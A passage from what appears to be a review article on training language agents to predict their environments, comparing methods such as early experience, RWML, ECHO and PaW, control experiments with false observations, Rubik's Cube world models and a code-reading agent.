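| Early experience | Before imitation | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML) | Before RL | ALFWorld | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| ECHO | During RL | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Policy and world-model co-training (PaW) | During RL | ALFWorld | 70.0% | 77.9% |

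The rows use different models and settings, so they don't show which method is best.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a training method, called early experience, that needs no reward. They started with expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposed several actions of its own, and the environment showed what each would lead to. In one version, the agent first learned to predict these results and then imitated the expert. In another, it wrote explanations of why the expert's action had led to a better result, and learned to produce both the explanation and the action.

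Both versions beat plain imitation with all three main models on all eight sets of tasks, which included online shopping, travel planning and using software tools. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first version raised success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 80.5% to 85.9%, and the gain was larger in unfamiliar settings. When Zhang and colleagues asked for explanations of the expert's choices without showing the agent what other actions led to, success fell to 74.2%. Agents trained on early experience still did better than plain imitators after a further stage of RL.

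An imitator can therefore benefit from experiments even without a reward, as Foster and colleagues' theoretical example suggested. But the added training gave the imitator more text from the environment as well as knowledge of consequences, and either could explain the gain. None of the comparisons tried to separate the two by training on actions paired with the wrong results.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML; Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to teach prediction. The agent reasons about an action and then describes what it expects to happen. A separate model turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the two lists are similar enough. The reward depends only on the prediction's accuracy, so the information still comes from observing what happened.

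The prediction stage alone raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Adding ordinary RL raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary RL without the prediction stage. In unfamiliar settings, the agent scored 90.1% with the prediction stage and 79.2% without it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to predict the exact words of the result initially lowered success to 2.8%. After RL, that agent scored 80.4%, about the same as with no prediction stage. Apparently, a language agent can spend its training learning wording that doesn't affect what it should do.

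ECHO adds prediction to the RL stage itself. Shrivastava and colleagues add one term to the usual loss for their command-line agents:

total loss = RL loss on the agent's commands + 0.05 × prediction loss on the computer's replies.

A failed attempt earns no reward but still shows how the computer responds, so it is useful for training. On held-out tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 54.9% to 63.7%, which matched RL on a version of the model that had first imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The reported doubling on TerminalBench-2.0 rests on few successes. In 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), the 14-billion-parameter model went from 23 successes to 48 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 12 to 23. The model that had started with expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35.

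When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the prediction weight from 0.05 to 0.2, training could collapse into behaviour that produced predictable replies but did nothing useful, because an agent that only has to predict well gains nothing from finishing its task.

PaW deals with unpredictable text more directly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, point out that replies contain details nobody could foresee, such as product names and identification numbers. With the standard loss, the training pressure on a word is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so a random identifier with *p* = 0.01 gets a pressure of 0.99. PaW's loss changes the pressure to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 for the identifier. PaW also ignores words that already have a probability above 0.2, and trains less on prediction when the agent is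 earning high rewards.

On ALFWorld, PaW raised a small model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9%, while the standard loss lowered it to 68.5%. The largest gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to shop online. RL alone left its success rate at 4.0%, because with so few successes it had almost no rewards to learn from. PaW raised the rate to 62.2%, because predicting its environment gave the model something to learn until the first successes came.

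### Wrong observations and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the apparent explanation for these results, that better predictions make better agents, by repeating RWML's prediction stage with two kinds of false information. In the mismatched condition, the target was a real observation from the same environment that had followed a different action in a different situation. In the coin-flip condition, each prediction had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content.

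All the trained agents had the same model, prompts and number of training steps, and none received a reward for completing tasks. These were the results on ALFWorld when the prompt listed the possible actions:

| Prediction training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Steps with no action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
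| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

Training on true observations improved single-attempt success by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the agent's predictions much worse than before training. Training on coin flips produced 73%. The agents trained on true observations did better than the others when they had one attempt, but not when they had many.

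The last column suggests that much of the improvement came from avoiding actions that the environment couldn't carry out. The untrained model wasted nearly two-thirds of its steps on such actions, and all three kinds of training greatly reduced this share. The trained agents also stopped repeating the same actions in loops. The gain from coin flips must have come from abilities the model already had, as with the random rewards in mathematics that Hou and colleagues describe. Even the measured accuracy of the predictions rose by 7 points with coin flips, compared with 11 points with true observations.

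When the prompt didn't list the actions, agents trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, compared with 14.5% for agents trained on mismatched observations and 14.3% for those trained on coin flips. In a second environment, ScienceWorld, training on true observations nearly doubled prediction accuracy but raised success only from 0.7% to 1.7%.

Lu and colleagues had run similar controls on PaW and got the opposite result. They trained one agent on shuffled observations and another on random words:

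| Observations used with RL | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| True | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Shuffled | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random words | 69.8% | 60.8% |

PaW kept 28% of its gain on ALFWorld and 8% on WebShop with shuffled observations, and almost none with random words. The gain therefore depended mostly on learning what actually followed each action.

The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on what the agent can already do. The agents in the audit had never trained on the task's reward, so any training that made their output more orderly helped. The agents in PaW were also learning from successful attempts, which would teach them to give valid actions and avoid loops. That left prediction to add only knowledge of the environment. This explanation is still a guess, because the tests also used different models and different ways of predicting.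 Training each of the audit's agents further with ordinary RL would test it directly.

For now, the audit casts doubt on the gain from 13.0% to 32.6% after RWML's prediction stage alone. It is weaker evidence about the later gain, from 81.0% to 87.9%, because it stopped before that stage. ECHO and early experience need similar controls, though ECHO greatly improved its agents' predictions of how the computer would reply to another model's commands.

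### Rubik's Cubes and the quality of the model

If accurate predictions help RL, agents with better world models should gain more from RL training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small networks that learned to solve Rubik's Cubes. Each network received a scrambled cube and then produced a list of moves. It did not receive the cube again after the first move, so it could track the current colours only by working out what its moves had done. A probe that reads those colours from the network therefore comes closer to finding a world model than one that reads a board already given in the input.

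Researchers trained some networks to predict the colour of every square on a cube after a series of random moves, before training them to solve cubes. They trained 41 networks for each of two cube sizes, varying only the amount of prediction training. For each size, all 41 then had the same short fine-tuning on correct solutions and the same RL, with a reward of 1 for a solved cube.

Networks from which the cube's colours were easier to read gained more from RL. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. When Gupta and colleagues left out the seven networks with the weakest world models, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. They argue that these networks behaved unusually because some could hardly solve a cube, but leaving them out makes the relationship look stronger than it is across all the networks. For the 3×3×3 cube, the quality of the world model also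 correlated with the final share of cubes solved, at 0.98 across all the networks.

The networks with more practice had also had more training of every kind, so the correlation can't show that their knowledge of the cube caused the larger gains. The researchers got better evidence by replacing the colours represented inside a network with those of another cube. Networks that had practised prediction were then more likely to choose a good move for the new cube, which shows that they were using their representation of the cube.

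RL also helped. In a separate comparison, networks that learned from solutions to half the cubes and then practised on the other half by RL did better than networks that learned from all the solutions, with the largest difference on the hardest cubes. When prediction and fine-tuning shared a fixed amount of data, long training worked best with only about an eighth of the data used for prediction. The rules of the cube never changed, so these results don't show whether the networks could handle a cube that turned differently.

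### A world model that the agent can read

An agent may not need to learn a world model if someone has already written one. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra read the source code of games and simulators, wrote programs to play them, then tested and improved those programs. The finished programs ran without the language model.

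The coding agent's programs beat model-free RL in 15 of the 16 tasks where the agent could test them. In one task, where a character has to find a key and open a door, the agent needed 1,789 steps in the environment to reach 80% success, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. DreamerV3 still did better at making a two-legged robot walk. The coding agent's programs also did worse than several RL methods at controlling simulated walking robots when the agent had only recorded data and the source code, which gives the equations of motion but not a good way to walk.

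Zhang and colleagues then hid the source code. The agent could still read a description of the task and test its programs, and it did nearly as well in many cases. It solved the four maze-like tasks every time with or without the code. In StarCraft battles, it won 91.5% without the code and 96.2% with it. The code mattered far more when the agent couldn't experiment. In a simulated kitchen with few complete demonstrations, access to the code raised the score from 40.9 to 96.2 out of 100. The tasks are public, however, so Astra may have learned about the hidden code in training.

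The experiment shows that an agent can learn about a particular world from a description and then use that knowledge with little or no new reward. It can't show that RL is unnecessary, because developers had trained Astra by imitation and RL long before it attempted these tasks.

### Prediction, reward or both

RL can even make an agent's predictions worse. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the RWML experiment and measured the probability each agent gave to the true result of an action. The prediction stage raised this probability. Ordinary RL on the original model lowered it, even though success on ALFWorld rose from 17.7% to 78.3%. When RL followed the prediction stage, most of the increase in probability remained, and success reached 84.4%. The replication isn't fully independent, because the two papers share several authors.

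An agent that becomes good at a task also sees less of its world. The original model visited an average of 14.8 different states per task, and the agent trained only by reward visited 8.1. The agent trained first on prediction and then by reward visited 9.7, in about the same number of turns. Suau and colleagues describe this narrowing of experience in RL agents with settled routines, and it leaves an agent with less to learn from when something changes.

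Xu and colleagues also compared how the two stages changed the network's weights. The two updates relied on much the same features of the input but changed the output in largely different ways. When the researchers removed the part of the RL update that overlapped with the prediction stage's 500 main output directions, success did not fall. RL therefore seems to have added something separate from the ability to predict.

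Continuing to train on prediction during RL was less helpful. It raised success from 87.0% to 90.4% in familiar settings but lowered it from 81.8% to 79.5% in unfamiliar ones. In PaW, by contrast, training on prediction during RL raised success in unfamiliar ALFWorld settings from 66.7% to 76.3%. An agent that predicts better therefore won't always generalise better.

On this evidence, an agent learns what actions do mainly by observing their results, with or without a reward. The agent learns from reward which results to aim for. As the agent improves, reward also leads it to situations that a beginner would never reach, which provide new results to learn from. MuZero shows that reward can also produce a useful model, but mainly of what matters to the agent's own way of playing. Sutton's description of an agent similarly separates learning what actions do from learning which results to aim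 for.
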